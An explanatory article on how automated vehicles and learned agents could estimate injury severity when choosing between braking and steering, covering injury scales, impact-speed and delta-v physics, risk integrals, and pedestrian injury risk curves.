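# Can learned agents judge how badly a collision would hurt someone when choosing an evasive action?

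## Harm severity and its place in an evasive decision

Automated vehicles and robots avoid most collisions by detecting a hazard early and slowing down. When a hazard appears too late for that, the machine must choose an evasive action, which is braking, steering or any other movement made to avoid a collision or reduce its harm. Every available action may risk contact, but some can injure people much less severely than others. To choose on that basis, the machine needs to estimate the injury before the crash. In current systems, much of that estimate would come from learned agents, which are systems whose perception, prediction or choice of action is at least partly learned from data.

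Suppose a pedestrian steps out from between stopped cars, and the approaching car can either brake in its lane or steer towards a parked car. Whether it will hit anyone depends on geometry and timing. How badly a collision would hurt someone is a separate question, and the answer may differ for the pedestrian, the people in the moving car and anyone in the parked car. The choice of action then has to weigh these possible injuries against each other. An agent can do well at one of these tasks and badly at another. For example, it might predict contact to the centimetre but be unable to tell whether that contact would cause a bruise or a broken pelvis.

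A similar case occurred in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026. A nine-year-old girl got out of a car in a queue near her school and crossed the road quickly in front of it. A driverless Waymo car travelling at 17 mph braked but struck her near its front-right headlight. She reported minor injuries, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) reports that the car slowed to under 6 mph before contact and that, according to the company's model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. Both outcomes involve one collision with one child and differ only in severity. Both impact speeds come only from Waymo; the NTSB confirmed the 17 mph but gave no speed at contact.

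NHTSA, the US vehicle-safety regulator, opened an investigation into whether the car had shown appropriate caution as it approached, given the school nearby, the other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles. Approaching more slowly, before any evasive action begins, lowers the severity of a possible collision.

Once the emergency has begun, the choice between braking and steering can change both the chance of a collision and the impact speed. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (Arab, Khaleghi and Aslansefat, 2026) reports 1,880 simulated emergencies at a T-junction, with varying car speed, time to collision and road grip. Steering manoeuvres avoided 81% of the collisions and left a mean residual impact speed of 9.0 km/h, compared with 18.9 km/h for emergency braking alone. These results make a strong case for steering at that junction,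 but they do not settle the choice in the example above, because a car that swerves can hit somebody else at its remaining speed.

### Measuring severity

Severity is how badly someone gets hurt if the collision happens, regardless of how likely the collision is. Crash researchers commonly record it on the Abbreviated Injury Scale (AIS), published by the Association for the Advancement of Automotive Medicine (AAAM). Coders score each injury separately from 1 (minor) to 6 (maximal), according to AAAM's *Abbreviated Injury Scale (AIS)*. The score includes the threat to life, but a 6 does not mean that the patient died. Coders reserve it for certain specific injuries, as AAAM's *AIS FAQ's* explains.

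A person's maximum AIS score (MAIS) is the score of their most severe injury. In 2013, the European Commission and its road-safety group agreed to define serious injury as a MAIS of 3 or more, written MAIS 3+. MAIS doesn't reflect how many injuries someone has, so a person with one AIS 3 injury and a person with AIS 3 injuries in three body regions both have a MAIS of 3. Hospitals often use the Injury Severity Score instead, which sums the squares of the highest scores in three body regions. The first person would score 9 and the second 27, and any score above 15 counts as serious.

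An agent can't observe an AIS score before a crash, so it has to work from physical quantities. For a pedestrian, the main one is impact speed, the speed of the striking vehicle at the moment of contact. The vehicle's weight matters little because even a small car is far heavier than a person. The height of its front end matters more because it determines where the vehicle hits the body, as the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body, explains in *Vehicle height compounds dangers of speed for pedestrians* (2024).

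The usual predictor of injury for people inside a vehicle is delta-v, the change in that vehicle's velocity during the crash. When two vehicles of unequal mass collide, conservation of momentum means that the lighter one has the larger delta-v, so its occupants are at greater risk (Wieberneit, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2025, *Momentum-Based Access and Speed Control for Improved Safety in Heterogeneous Road Networks*). Severity also depends on the collision configuration, which is the parts of the two parties that meet and the angle at which they do. When the front of one car hits another car's door, the people behind the door are usually hurt more than the passengers of the striking car. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, use this case and that of a cyclist hitting a car to argue that one collision has a different severity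 for each person in it. A planner that estimates only the danger to its own car will miss most of the harm in the cyclist's case.

An injury risk curve links these physical quantities to the medical scale. It is a function that researchers fit to crash data, and it returns the probability of an injury of a given severity from impact speed or delta-v, sometimes with other factors such as front-end height. With such a curve, an agent can compare its options by expected harm. For an action *a*,

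expected harm(*a*) = Σᵢ pᵢ(*a*) × sᵢ(*a*)

where pᵢ is the probability that person *i* is in a collision, sᵢ is the severity for that person if so, and the sum runs over everyone the action affects. In practice the speed and angle of the contact are uncertain as well. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Estimation for Automated Driving*, therefore define risk as an integral: severity at every possible combination of position, heading and speed that counts as a collision, weighted by how probable that combination is.

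### Why a count of collisions is a poor stand-in

If severity is constant, it factors out of that integral, leaving the probability of collision multiplied by a fixed number. Scoring an agent only by how often it collides therefore assumes that all collisions are equally severe.

They do not. From 202 US crashes involving pedestrians aged 16 or over, IIHS researchers estimated that a pedestrian struck at 20 mph has an 18% chance of a serious injury and a 1% chance of dying. At 35 mph the figures are 67% and 19%. Now compare an agent that hits three pedestrians at 20 mph with one that hits a single pedestrian at 35 mph. By count, the agent with three collisions is three times worse. By expected serious injuries it comes out slightly better, at 0.54 against 0.67. By expected deaths it is about six times better, at 0.03 against 0.19. (The sample had no younger children in it, so these percentages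 do not carry over directly to a case like the one in Santa Monica.)

Counting collisions is still useful, because they are easy to observe without medical records and an agent that has fewer of them at similar speeds is safer. The count becomes a problem when an agent learns to minimise it. Many driving agents learn by reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries actions in simulation and receives numerical rewards and penalties for the results. Collision penalties are among the most common terms in these reward schemes, according to *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025). In *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), any collision carries a 50-point penalty, whatever the speed. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) uses a penalty of 10 points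 for hitting a vehicle and 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. The difference reflects that some people are less protected than others, but the penalty is the same for a pedestrian struck at walking pace as for one struck at 35 mph.

### Calibration and ranking

An agent's estimates of severity can be good in two ways. They are calibrated if the probabilities match observed frequencies, so about 10% of the collisions given a 10% risk of serious injury do seriously injure someone. They rank correctly if the worse of two collisions always gets the higher estimate, even if the estimates themselves are inaccurate.

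Good calibration does not guarantee that an agent ranks collisions correctly by risk, or vice versa. If an agent assigned every struck pedestrian the average rate of serious injury as their estimated risk, it would be calibrated over the whole population but could not distinguish an impact at 15 mph from one at 50 mph. An agent that doubled every true risk (up to some ceiling) would rank collisions perfectly but overestimate the risk in all of them.

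When both options are certain to end in a collision, the agent only needs to rank them by severity. If braking means hitting one person at 20 mph and steering means hitting another at 35 mph, it only needs to know which is worse. But the ranking has to compare the total harm of each option. Ordering individual injuries by severity is not enough to choose between light injuries to three people and a grave injury to one, because the choice depends on how much worse the grave injury is.

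In most emergencies the outcomes are less certain, and the difficult choices are between a likely minor collision and an unlikely severe one. Suppose braking leaves an 80% chance of hitting the pedestrian at 20 mph, while swerving leaves a 15% chance of hitting someone else at 35 mph. Using the IIHS percentages for serious injury, the expected harm is 0.8 × 0.18 = 0.144 for braking and 0.15 × 0.67 = 0.10 for swerving, so the agent should swerve. An agent that estimates the two injury risks at 10% and 90% would rank the collisions correctly but still brake, because it would calculate an expected harm of 0.08 for braking and 0.135 for swerving.

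Braking is 5.3 times as likely as swerving to cause a collision (80% against 15%), so swerving is the better choice as long as its collision would be less than 5.3 times as severe. The true ratio is 3.7, but the agent estimated 9 and wrongly chose to brake. The agent needs only correct ratios to make this choice, so it would still choose well if it overstated every risk by the same factor. But calibration is the property that researchers can check against crash records, and calibrated estimates also have the right ratios. Absolute values matter too when the agent has to compare a risk with a fixed limit or weigh it against something other than injury.

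Two perfectly calibrated agents can act differently because their designers chose different points on the injury scale. In the same example, if the agent minimises deaths instead of serious injuries, braking scores 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008 and swerving scores 0.15 × 0.19 = 0.029, so braking is now clearly right.

### Three kinds of agent

What counts as an accurate severity estimate depends on where the agent holds that estimate, if it holds one at all. The estimate is explicit in a planner with an injury model, the planner being the part of an autonomous system that compares possible movements and selects one. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes a planner that generates many candidate paths for the next moments. A neural network predicts where other road users will go, and the planner uses these predictions to calculate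 each path's probability of collision. It multiplies this by the probability of MAIS 3+ injury, which it calculates from delta-v using a formula fitted to US crash records. It sets aside paths that exceed a maximum acceptable risk unless nothing better exists, picks the remaining path that scores best on risk, comfort and travel time, and repeats the process at the next time step. When no valid path remains, it ranks paths by risk alone.

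For such a planner, accuracy means ordinary calibration, and anyone with crash data can test the harm formula separately from the rest of the car. Geisslinger and colleagues left age and sex out of the formula on ethical grounds, so it could be right on average but underestimate the harm to a frail pedestrian.

A policy trained by reward maps a situation directly to an action without outputting a severity estimate, so whatever it has learned about severity shows only in its actions. In *How to Brake?*, Wang, Sidorenko and Thunberg (2025) trained a policy that outputs only a deceleration for the middle car in a line of three when the leading car brakes hard. The penalty used in training adds up the harm to all three vehicles. Full braking is not always the least harmful response, because the car behind may then run into the middle one.

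Porav and Newman (2019), in *Imminent Collision Mitigation with Reinforcement Learning and Vision*, trained two policies that both brake and steer. One received a penalty for each person involved in a collision, and the other received a penalty based on injury risk curves. A second network estimates future penalties during training, but it is used only to improve the policy, and the car acts on the policy's output. The accuracy of such an agent therefore has to be measured by how little harm its actions cause. A tester can put it in a scenario, work out the injuries that follow from its action, and compare them with those from the other actions it could have taken. Even with a good result, the tester could not tell whether the policy had learned to judge severity or only to keep its distance from objects.

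General-purpose models have no driving or injury module. A vision-language model (VLM) takes images or video together with text and answers in text; a vision-language-action model (VLA) builds on a VLM and has further training to output robot movements. Researchers can ask a VLM directly how badly someone would be hurt. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark in which models read scenarios drawn from hospital injury reports, name the likeliest injury, grade it on a short scale up to severe, and say whether a proposed action would raise or lower the danger. In a video version, they identify the last moment when someone could have stepped in. Models are scored on correct answers and on the share of severe cases they catch. A model could do very well on both without its "severe" corresponding to any particular probability,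 so a high score is evidence that the model can rank cases by severity but doesn't show whether its judgments are calibrated.

Researchers can also ask a general-purpose model to act. In *DrivingBench*, Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler (2026) let four such models drive a real Toyota Corolla around a cone course in a parking lot by sending steering and speed commands. Only GPT-6 Astra finished, on its second attempt. Two of the others accurately described their mistakes between attempts but then drove much as before. The course had no pedestrians and did not test injury judgement, but these two models' failure to correct mistakes they had described is a reason to measure judgement and action separately. A model that judges is accurate if it assigns the right grade of injury and any probabilities it states are calibrated. Accuracy in acting means achieving a low-harm outcome, the same standard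 used for a trained policy.

### How little time there is

The agent also has to act before the collision. Porav and Newman set their scenarios between 0.25 and 1.5 seconds before impact, because an earlier braking system trained by reinforcement learning had already avoided every collision at 1.5 seconds or more. At 17 mph, a car covers about 11 metres in 1.5 seconds. *Seeing Before Colliding* (2026) reports that in the roundabouts and intersections of one driving simulator, contact was essentially unavoidable by the time the other vehicle came into the camera's view.

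Explicit planners keep the injury model simple so that a car can estimate harm while driving. Geisslinger and colleagues, for example, use one logistic formula for each type of road user. Trained policies are also fast, since they are often small networks that go from input to action in a single pass.

General-purpose models look too slow to choose an evasive action in an emergency. In *DrivingBench*, the car kept moving while the model processed its next action, and acting on out-of-date camera images was a common failure, even with the speed capped at 3.5 metres per second (about 8 mph). GPT-6 Astra took 4 minutes and 44 seconds to finish a 127-metre course on its one successful attempt. Ramabadran and colleagues ran the models at medium reasoning effort through their makers' agent software and a phone hotspot, so the delay reflects the whole setup, not only the model. Such a model might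 still help by recognising a school queue and slowing the car in advance, but nothing in these runs suggests that it could choose between braking and steering once a child had run out.

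## Predicting where and how fast a collision will happen

Before an agent can estimate an injury, it has to predict the collision that would cause it. It can calculate impact speed and delta-v with elementary mechanics if it knows the speeds, masses and distances involved.

### Speed at the moment of contact

Suppose a car travelling at speed v₀ brakes with a constant deceleration *a*. After *t* seconds its speed is v₀ − *at* and it has covered v₀*t* − ½*at*² metres. Eliminating *t* gives its speed after braking over a distance *d*:

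v_impact = √(v₀² − 2*ad*)

A car travelling at speed v₀ and braking at a constant deceleration *a* stops in time if 2*ad* is at least v₀², where *d* is the distance left to the obstacle when braking begins. This distance is shorter than the gap *D* at the moment the hazard appears, because the car keeps its full speed while its software reacts and its brakes build up pressure. If that takes τ seconds, then *d* = *D* − v₀τ.

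If a pedestrian steps out 19 metres ahead of a car travelling at 15 m/s (34 mph), and the car can brake at 7 m/s², it stops after 16.1 metres if it brakes immediately. With a delay of 0.3 seconds, the car travels 4.5 metres before braking and hits the pedestrian at 4.7 m/s (10 mph). With a delay of 0.5 seconds, it hits the pedestrian at 8 m/s (18 mph). The extra 0.2 seconds leaves only three metres less for braking, but the impact speed rises sharply because a braking car loses the most speed per metre just before it stops.

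For the same reason, the predicted impact speed becomes less reliable as the car gets closer to stopping in time. Differentiating the formula with *d* held fixed gives

∂v_impact / ∂v₀ = v₀ / v_impact

so a small error in the approach speed grows by the ratio of the approach speed to the impact speed. For the same car:

| Distance braked | Impact speed | Growth of a small error in approach speed |
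|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 12.4 m/s | 1.2 times |
| 10 m | 9.2 m/s | 1.6 times |
| 14 m | 5.4 m/s | 2.8 times |
| 16 m | 1.0 m/s | 15 times |

The last figure holds only for very small errors. If the car were travelling at 16 m/s instead of 15, it would hit at 5.7 m/s after 16 metres of braking, and at 14 m/s it would stop in time.

The Waymo car in Santa Monica slowed from 17 mph to just under 6 mph. Taking 6 mph as the impact speed, the same braking over the same distance would have meant the car hit at 8.4 mph if it had approached at 18 mph, and at 1.7 mph if it had approached at 16 mph.

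The reaction delay increases the error further, because a faster car also travels farther before it brakes. With the delay included, the ratio becomes (v₀ + *a*τ) / v_impact, which is 2.3 instead of 1.9 in the half-second example. Errors in distance and deceleration grow in the same way, because those derivatives also have the impact speed in the denominator.

A car measures its own speed well, so when it predicts its own braking, the main source of error is usually the deceleration *a*, which depends on the road's grip. Approach speed becomes a bigger source of error when the agent has to predict how hard another vehicle will hit something, or when a vision-language model has to judge speed from video.

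The formula covers braking in a straight line. A car that steers without braking keeps nearly all its speed, so if the swerve fails, the car hits at close to v₀.

### From closing speed to delta-v

When two vehicles collide and stay together, momentum fixes their common speed afterwards. Wieberneit and colleagues work this through for a car *i* that runs into the back of a slower car *j*. The total momentum before the crash is *m*ᵢvᵢ + *m*ⱼvⱼ, and afterwards the combined mass *m*ᵢ + *m*ⱼ carries all of it. Subtracting each vehicle's original speed from the common speed gives

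Δvᵢ = *m*ⱼ / (*m*ᵢ + *m*ⱼ) × |vᵢ − vⱼ|

and the same expression with *m*ᵢ on top for car *j*. The vehicles share out the closing speed in inverse proportion to their masses. In the paper's example, a 200 kg motorcycle and a 20-tonne lorry meet at a closing speed of 10 m/s. The motorcycle's delta-v is 9.9 m/s and the lorry's is 0.1 m/s, whichever of them ran into the other.

The same formula shows why impact speed is enough to estimate harm to a pedestrian. When a 1,500 kg car hits a 75 kg person, the person's speed changes by 95% of the impact speed, and doubling the car's mass would raise that only to 98%.

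For vehicles that meet at an angle, the closing speed is the length of the difference between two velocity vectors. Geisslinger and colleagues use this version in their planner:

Δv_A = *m*_B / (*m*_A + *m*_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2v_A v_B cos α)

where α is the angle between the two directions of travel. Two equally heavy cars doing 15 and 10 m/s each have a delta-v of 2.5 m/s if one runs into the back of the other (α = 0°). At a right angle it is 9.0 m/s, and head-on (α = 180°) it is 12.5 m/s. The speeds are the same in all three crashes, so an agent that predicts both speeds correctly but gets the other car's heading wrong can still be out by a factor of five.

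### A parked car and a pole

Suppose the car cannot stop and must hit either an empty parked car of its own mass or a rigid pole. Against the parked car, the mass fraction is one half, so a 15 m/s impact gives a delta-v of 7.5 m/s. The pole is fixed to the ground, so it behaves like an object of enormous mass. The fraction is then practically one, and the delta-v is the full 15 m/s. If the agent mistakes one object for the other, its predicted delta-v is wrong by a factor of two, even if it predicts the speed and timing of the impact perfectly. The risk of injury usually changes by more than a factor of two.

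The energy absorbed by the striking car differs even more. Against the pole, its structure absorbs all of its kinetic energy, ½*mv*². The crash with the parked car dissipates half as much, and that energy is split between the two cars. If the cars are equally stiff, the striking car absorbs a quarter as much as it would against the pole.

Crash testers use the same arithmetic. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety drives cars into a stationary barrier at 40 mph, and its *Moderate overlap front* describes this as representing a crash between two vehicles each going just under 40 mph. Two equal cars meeting head-on at 40 mph each have a closing speed of 80 mph, and half of that is the barrier test's 40 mph.

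Real objects fall between the two ideals. A thin pole may snap, which lowers the striking car's delta-v. A parked car with locked wheels resists being pushed, but the impact is brief. *A Supplemental Analysis of Selected Two-Vehicle Front-to-Rear Collisions* (Leifer, 2013) puts the duration of such an impact at 0.125 to 0.15 seconds. In that time, tyres that can slow a car at 7 m/s² change its speed by only about 1 m/s.

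At least one commercial driving system has misjudged a pole. On 21 May 2024, an empty driverless Waymo car hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over at low speed in a Phoenix alley, injuring nobody. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) explains that a collision could occur if the perception system gave a pole a "low damage score", the pole stood in the car's intended path within the road, the map showed no hard road edge in front of it, and there was nothing else nearby for the car to avoid. In the recall, which covered 672 vehicles, Waymo changed how the software responds to poles and added hard edges around them to the map.

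The recall report describes a car on public roads that used a damage score to estimate how much an object would matter in a collision, and hit the object when the score was too low. The report does not specify how the software calculates the score or whether the score reflects injury to people.

### Rebound and off-centre impacts

These delta-v formulas assume that the vehicles do not bounce apart and that the force passes through both centres of mass. Engineers describe rebound with the coefficient of restitution *e*, which is the vehicles' separation speed divided by their closing speed. Including rebound multiplies delta-v by (1 + *e*). According to *Vehicle Restitution Response in Low Velocity Collisions* (1993), *e* is about 0.1 in medium- and high-speed crashes and much higher at very low speeds.

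Leifer recalculated delta-v for 106 front-to-rear crashes from a US government database. Accounting for rebound raised the values by 10% to 13% on average. The equation he used gives a coefficient of restitution (*e*) of 0.215 at a closing speed of 15 mph and zero above about 37 mph, so ignoring rebound understates delta-v more in slow crashes than in fast ones.

Correcting an agent's delta-v for rebound could nevertheless make its injury estimates worse. The delta-v figures in the database come from WinSMASH, a reconstruction program that also assumes no rebound. Wang (2022), in *MAIS(05/08) Injury Probability Curves as Functions of Delta V*, fitted the US government's injury curves to WinSMASH values. If those values are too low, an agent that enters a corrected, higher delta-v will overestimate the risk, so its delta-v needs to be based on the same rebound assumption as the curve. Wang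 also warns that WinSMASH estimates may vary more for rollovers, sideswipes and impacts with narrow objects, so the data are weaker for poles than for ordinary collisions between cars.

An off-centre impact makes a vehicle spin. Its centre of mass then changes speed by less than the formula predicts, while someone sitting far from the centre may be thrown sideways. In a glancing impact, the vehicles slide past each other and never reach a common speed. Adding the angle α to the formula solves neither problem, because it still treats each vehicle as a point.

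### Which parts meet

Two crashes with the same delta-v can injure people very differently. The front of a car has a crush zone, which folds and absorbs energy before the cabin deforms. IIHS's *About our tests* explains that the main crush structures sit in the middle half of the front end. If only the outer quarter of the front hits a tree or pole, the force goes into the wheel and suspension instead. The wheel often moves back into the footwell and seriously injures the driver's legs and feet.

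This matters for an evasive action because a swerve may clear only part of an obstacle, so the car hits with a corner instead of its whole front. The delta-v formula gives the same answer for both impacts, and a more detailed model that includes spin might even give the corner impact a lower delta-v. A planner using delta-v alone would not penalize the partial swerve and might prefer it, although the corner impact bypasses the structures that protect the cabin.

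How quickly the speed changes also matters. In IIHS's tests, part of the car's front hits a barrier, while in the government's test the full width does. According to IIHS, the full-width crash crushes the structure less, so the car decelerates harder and puts more demand on the seat belts and airbags. The partial crash is more likely to push the structure into the cabin.

The sides of a car have little space to absorb energy, and side crashes account for about a quarter of deaths among occupants of US passenger vehicles. When IIHS researchers drove real vehicles into the sides of others, the striking vehicles' frame rails, the stiffest parts of their fronts, punched into the middle of the struck vehicles' doors. A car that loses grip during a swerve can also slide sideways into a pole. The US government tests such pole crashes at 20 mph, compared with 35 mph for its full-width frontal test.

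For rear-end collisions, Wieberneit and colleagues use the government's injury curves and allow a delta-v of 31 km/h for the struck car but only 23 km/h for the striking car, at the same 1% risk of a MAIS 3+ injury.

The first collision may also cause a second. In the example above, the parked car and the car that hit it move off together at 7.5 m/s (17 mph), putting anyone standing behind the parked car in their path. An agent must continue the simulation past the first contact to detect this second impact, and it can use the shared speed from the momentum calculation as the starting speed.

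### When the contact itself is uncertain

So far the speeds, positions and headings have been known. In practice an agent has only a distribution over them. *Risk Estimation for Automated Driving*, published in January 2026, offers a general way to compute the risk integral introduced earlier, which combines that distribution with severity. Tolksdorf and colleagues write it as

R = ∫ *s*(θ, v_e, v_o) *p*(**z**) d**z**

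where v_e and v_o are the speeds of the automated car and the other vehicle, θ is the angle between them, and *s* is the severity of a collision with those values. The vector **z** contains the other vehicle's relative position, heading and speed, and *p* is its probability density. The integral runs over every **z** at which the two vehicles overlap.

That region is hard to describe for two rectangles at any angle, so the method covers each vehicle with a row of equal, overlapping circles, typically one each for the front, middle and rear. Two circles overlap when their centres are closer than the sum of their radii, which is easy to check. For each possible position of the other vehicle, the algorithm calculates the range of headings at which each pair of circles would touch.

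The circles also record which parts meet. Every pair has its own severity function, so with three circles per vehicle there are nine: front to front, front to middle and so on. If several pairs touch at the same heading, the algorithm averages their severities. This splits the headings into separate intervals *I*ₘ, each with an expected severity E[*s*ₘ] that already allows for the uncertain speed. With ρ and φ as the distance and direction of the other vehicle, the risk becomes

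R = ∫∫ *p*(φ, ρ) [ Σₘ ∫_{*I*ₘ} *p*(θ) E[*s*ₘ] dθ ] dρ dφ

If the errors are normally distributed and the severity function is simple, the integrals over speed and heading have exact solutions, so the computer has to evaluate only the two integrals over position numerically.

Because the circles extend slightly beyond the rectangles, the method never underestimates the probability of a collision. It can still underestimate severity, because it may average a dangerous contact with a mild one. The method also treats errors in position, heading and speed as independent, although drivers usually slow down when they turn.

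On a laptop, one estimate took 0.26 milliseconds with two circles per vehicle and 0.43 with three. Including severity as well as collision probability added less than 0.01 milliseconds. Tolksdorf and colleagues conclude that the method suits real-time planning, but that depends on how many estimates the planner needs. Each estimate covers a single road user at a single moment, so a planner that compares 50 paths at 20 moments against three road users needs 3,000 estimates. With three circles per vehicle, these would take 1.3 seconds if run one after another. To plan in real time, the planner would have to run them in parallel or compare fewer paths.

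The demonstration simulates five encounters between identical 1,000 kg cars: one head-on, one rear-end, and three in which a car doing 50 km/h hits the front, middle or rear of a stationary car's side. The estimated risk is a weighted energy, not a probability of injury. At first contact it was 2.0 × 10⁵ for the head-on case and 1.5 × 10⁵ for the rear-end case. For the side impacts it peaked at 1.21 × 10⁵ for the middle, 1.07 × 10⁵ for the front and 0.69 × 10⁵ for the rear.

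The order of the side impacts largely reflects weights the researchers chose by hand: 20 for a front hitting a middle section, 5 for front to front, and 1 for everything else. The cases therefore show that the method's results reflect such judgements, but they don't test whether the judgements are right.

The simulated cars pass through each other, which distorts the values after first contact. The rear-end estimate doubled after contact, to 3.1 × 10⁵, partly because the striking car kept driving through the other until their fronts overlapped. The paper suggests that some applications could restrict the estimate to a short interval ending when the collision starts. A planner like Geisslinger and colleagues', which scores a path by its highest risk at any moment, would need such a limit to avoid counting impossible collisions.

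In their February follow-up, Tolksdorf and colleagues built the estimator into a planner that adds up risk over the moments ahead, weighted by a discount function. In 683 simulated scenarios, also counting risk from the other road users' side lowered those users' risk scores by 8% to 22% and raised the automated car's own by 7% to 9%. The other vehicles did not react to the car, and the researchers set by hand how uncertain each was about the car's movements.

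### What kinetic energy leaves out

The severity function in the January demonstration is based on the energy that a crash dissipates. For vehicles that stay together, this is

½ × *m*_e *m*_o / (*m*_e + *m*_o) × (closing speed)²

Tolksdorf and colleagues keep the mass term but replace the squared closing speed with simpler expressions, because including the direction of travel might make the integrals impossible to solve exactly. They use v_e² + v_o² for a head-on crash and v_e² − v_o² when the automated car runs into the back of another. At the demonstration's speeds of 15 and 5 m/s, these expressions give 250 and 200, while the true squared closing speeds are 400 and 100. A head-on crash that dissipates four times as much energy as the rear-end one therefore counts as only 1.25 times as severe before the weights are applied.

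Energy is also a single number for the whole crash, so it doesn't distinguish the harm to a motorcyclist from the harm to a lorry driver. The problem is worst for pedestrians. When a 1,500 kg car hits an equally heavy parked car at 15 m/s, the crash dissipates about 84 kilojoules. Hitting a 75 kg pedestrian at the same speed dissipates about 8 kilojoules. A planner that minimised energy would therefore hit a pedestrian to avoid an empty parked car, unless it weighted pedestrian collisions more than ten times as heavily. The five cases avoid this problem because they involve only cars.

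*Risk-Aware Vehicle Trajectory Prediction Under Safety-Critical Scenarios* (2024) uses a different energy score, which is the sum of a fixed penalty for any collision, the obstacle's kinetic energy and a term for its relative speed. A parked car and a pole both have zero kinetic energy, so the kinetic energy term cannot distinguish them. The paper acknowledges that injury also depends on who the occupants are and on seat belts and other restraints, but leaves these out for simplicity.

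Tolksdorf and colleagues present their energy model as an example that more accurate severity functions could replace. One option is an injury risk curve for each pair of circles, but there is no exact formula for integrating the usual S-shaped curve over a normally distributed speed. The computer would have to approximate that integral too, either while driving or in advance.

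## Turning a predicted collision into a risk of injury

Once a planner has predicted an impact speed or a delta-v, it needs an injury risk curve to convert that number into a probability of serious injury. The reliability of that probability depends on which crashes researchers used to fit the curve and how they corrected for crashes missing from their data.

### How researchers fit a curve

Fitting an injury risk curve starts with crashes for which both the speed and the injuries are known. The IIHS percentages used earlier come from *A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States* (Monfort and Mueller, 2025), which used 202 crashes from two databases. For the 149 crashes in Michigan, a panel of experts simulated each crash at different speeds until the pedestrian's movements and points of contact matched the physical evidence. For the 53 crashes in California, New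 Jersey and Texas, investigators estimated the speed from the vehicles' event data recorders, how far the pedestrian was thrown, and other evidence. Each pedestrian's MAIS was determined from the injuries in their medical records.

For a MAIS 3+ curve, each crash counts as a yes if the pedestrian died or had a serious injury, and as a no otherwise. Logistic regression then assumes that the logarithm of the odds rises in a straight line with speed *v*:

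ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = β₀ + β₁*v*

Solving for *p* gives the usual S-shaped curve. The computer chooses β₀ and β₁ to maximise

Σᵢ wᵢ [yᵢ ln pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ)]

where yᵢ is 1 for a yes and 0 for a no, pᵢ is the curve's prediction for crash *i*, and wᵢ is the weight of that crash. Age, sex and other factors enter as extra terms next to speed.

Errors in the reconstructed speeds tend to flatten the curve, because they mix slow crashes with fast ones. *Impact Speed and a Pedestrian's Risk of Severe Injury or Death* (Tefft, 2011) tested this with data on 422 US pedestrians struck between 1994 and 1998. Replacing the least reliable speeds with statistical estimates lowered the speed at which the risk of death reaches 90% from 58 to 55 mph, but hardly changed the low end of the curve.

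### Correcting for too many severe crashes

Crash databases contain too many severe cases, because a crash that injures someone badly is more likely to produce a police report. One of the two IIHS databases also sought out severe crashes. Of the 202 pedestrians, 113 (56%) had serious injuries (MAIS 3 or more). Monfort and Mueller weighted each crash so that the mix of severities matched national statistics. A pedestrian with a MAIS of 1 has a weight of 2.4, and one with a MAIS of 4 has a weight of 0.1. The weighting reduces the share with serious injuries to 25%.

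Without this step, if a serious case is *k* times as likely as a milder one to enter the database, the fitted odds are *k* times too high at every speed. The two shares above imply a *k* of about 3.7. A true risk of 10% would then appear as 29%, and a true risk of 50% would appear as 79%.

Oversampling inflates some risks more than others, so it can change which action the agent chooses. In this example, the faster collision is five times as dangerous as the slower one, but the uncorrected curve makes it look only 2.7 times as dangerous. An agent using that curve would be too willing to risk a fast impact to avoid a slow one.

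Tefft's sample was less skewed. About 16% of its pedestrians died, compared with 8% nationally. Without weighting, the estimated speed for each level of risk would have been 2 to 4 mph too low.

The weights also depend on the national figures, which miss many unreported minor collisions. Tefft recalculated the curves assuming that 50% more people had minor or no injuries, and 10% more had incapacitating injuries, than the national figures show. The speed at which the risk of death reaches 10% rose from 23 to 26 mph, so published curves probably overstate the danger of slow impacts a little.

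### The IIHS pedestrian curve

Monfort and Mueller's formula for the probability of a MAIS 3+ injury or death is

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

*z* = −0.460 + 0.091*S* + 0.039*H* − 0.119*M* + 0.029*A* + 0.002*SH*

Each input is the difference from the sample's average:

- *S* is the impact speed in km/h, minus 42.79.
- *H* is the height in centimetres of the bonnet's leading edge, where the front of the vehicle turns into the bonnet, minus 85.25.
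- *M* is 1 for a male pedestrian and 0 for a female one, minus 0.59.
- *A* is the pedestrian's age in years, minus 42.42.

Subtracting the averages is essential, because software that used the raw values would return a risk of almost 100% for an average pedestrian struck at 24 km/h.

The correct answer there is 10%, because every term except speed is zero for an average pedestrian and vehicle, which gives *S* = −18.79 and *z* = −2.17. The paper reports a 50% risk at 49 km/h. The printed coefficients give 53% at that speed, a difference small enough to come from rounding. Every extra 10 km/h multiplies the odds of serious injury by about 2.5. Being 40 years older raises the risk as much as being hit about 13 km/h faster.

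Road-safety researchers often treat the 10% point as the highest "safe" impact speed. The Road Safety Foundation's *Determining Safe Speeds* (2025) explains that researchers chose 10% because at lower risks there are too few serious injuries to give reliable results. It also notes that some leg injuries with a MAIS of only 2 are life-changing, and that even a minor neck injury can have long-term effects. A planner that counts only MAIS 3+ injuries leaves out both kinds of injury.

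The height of the vehicle makes little difference in a slow impact and a large one in a fast impact, according to the figures in Monfort and Mueller's December 2024 preprint:

| Striking vehicle | Risk at 24 km/h | Risk at 56 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Car of median height (75 cm) | 9.4% | 51.8% |
| Pickup of median height (109 cm) | 10.8% | 90.5% |

A tall front end tends to hit an adult directly in the torso, above the centre of gravity, so it is more likely to throw the person forward into the vehicle's path than onto the bonnet.

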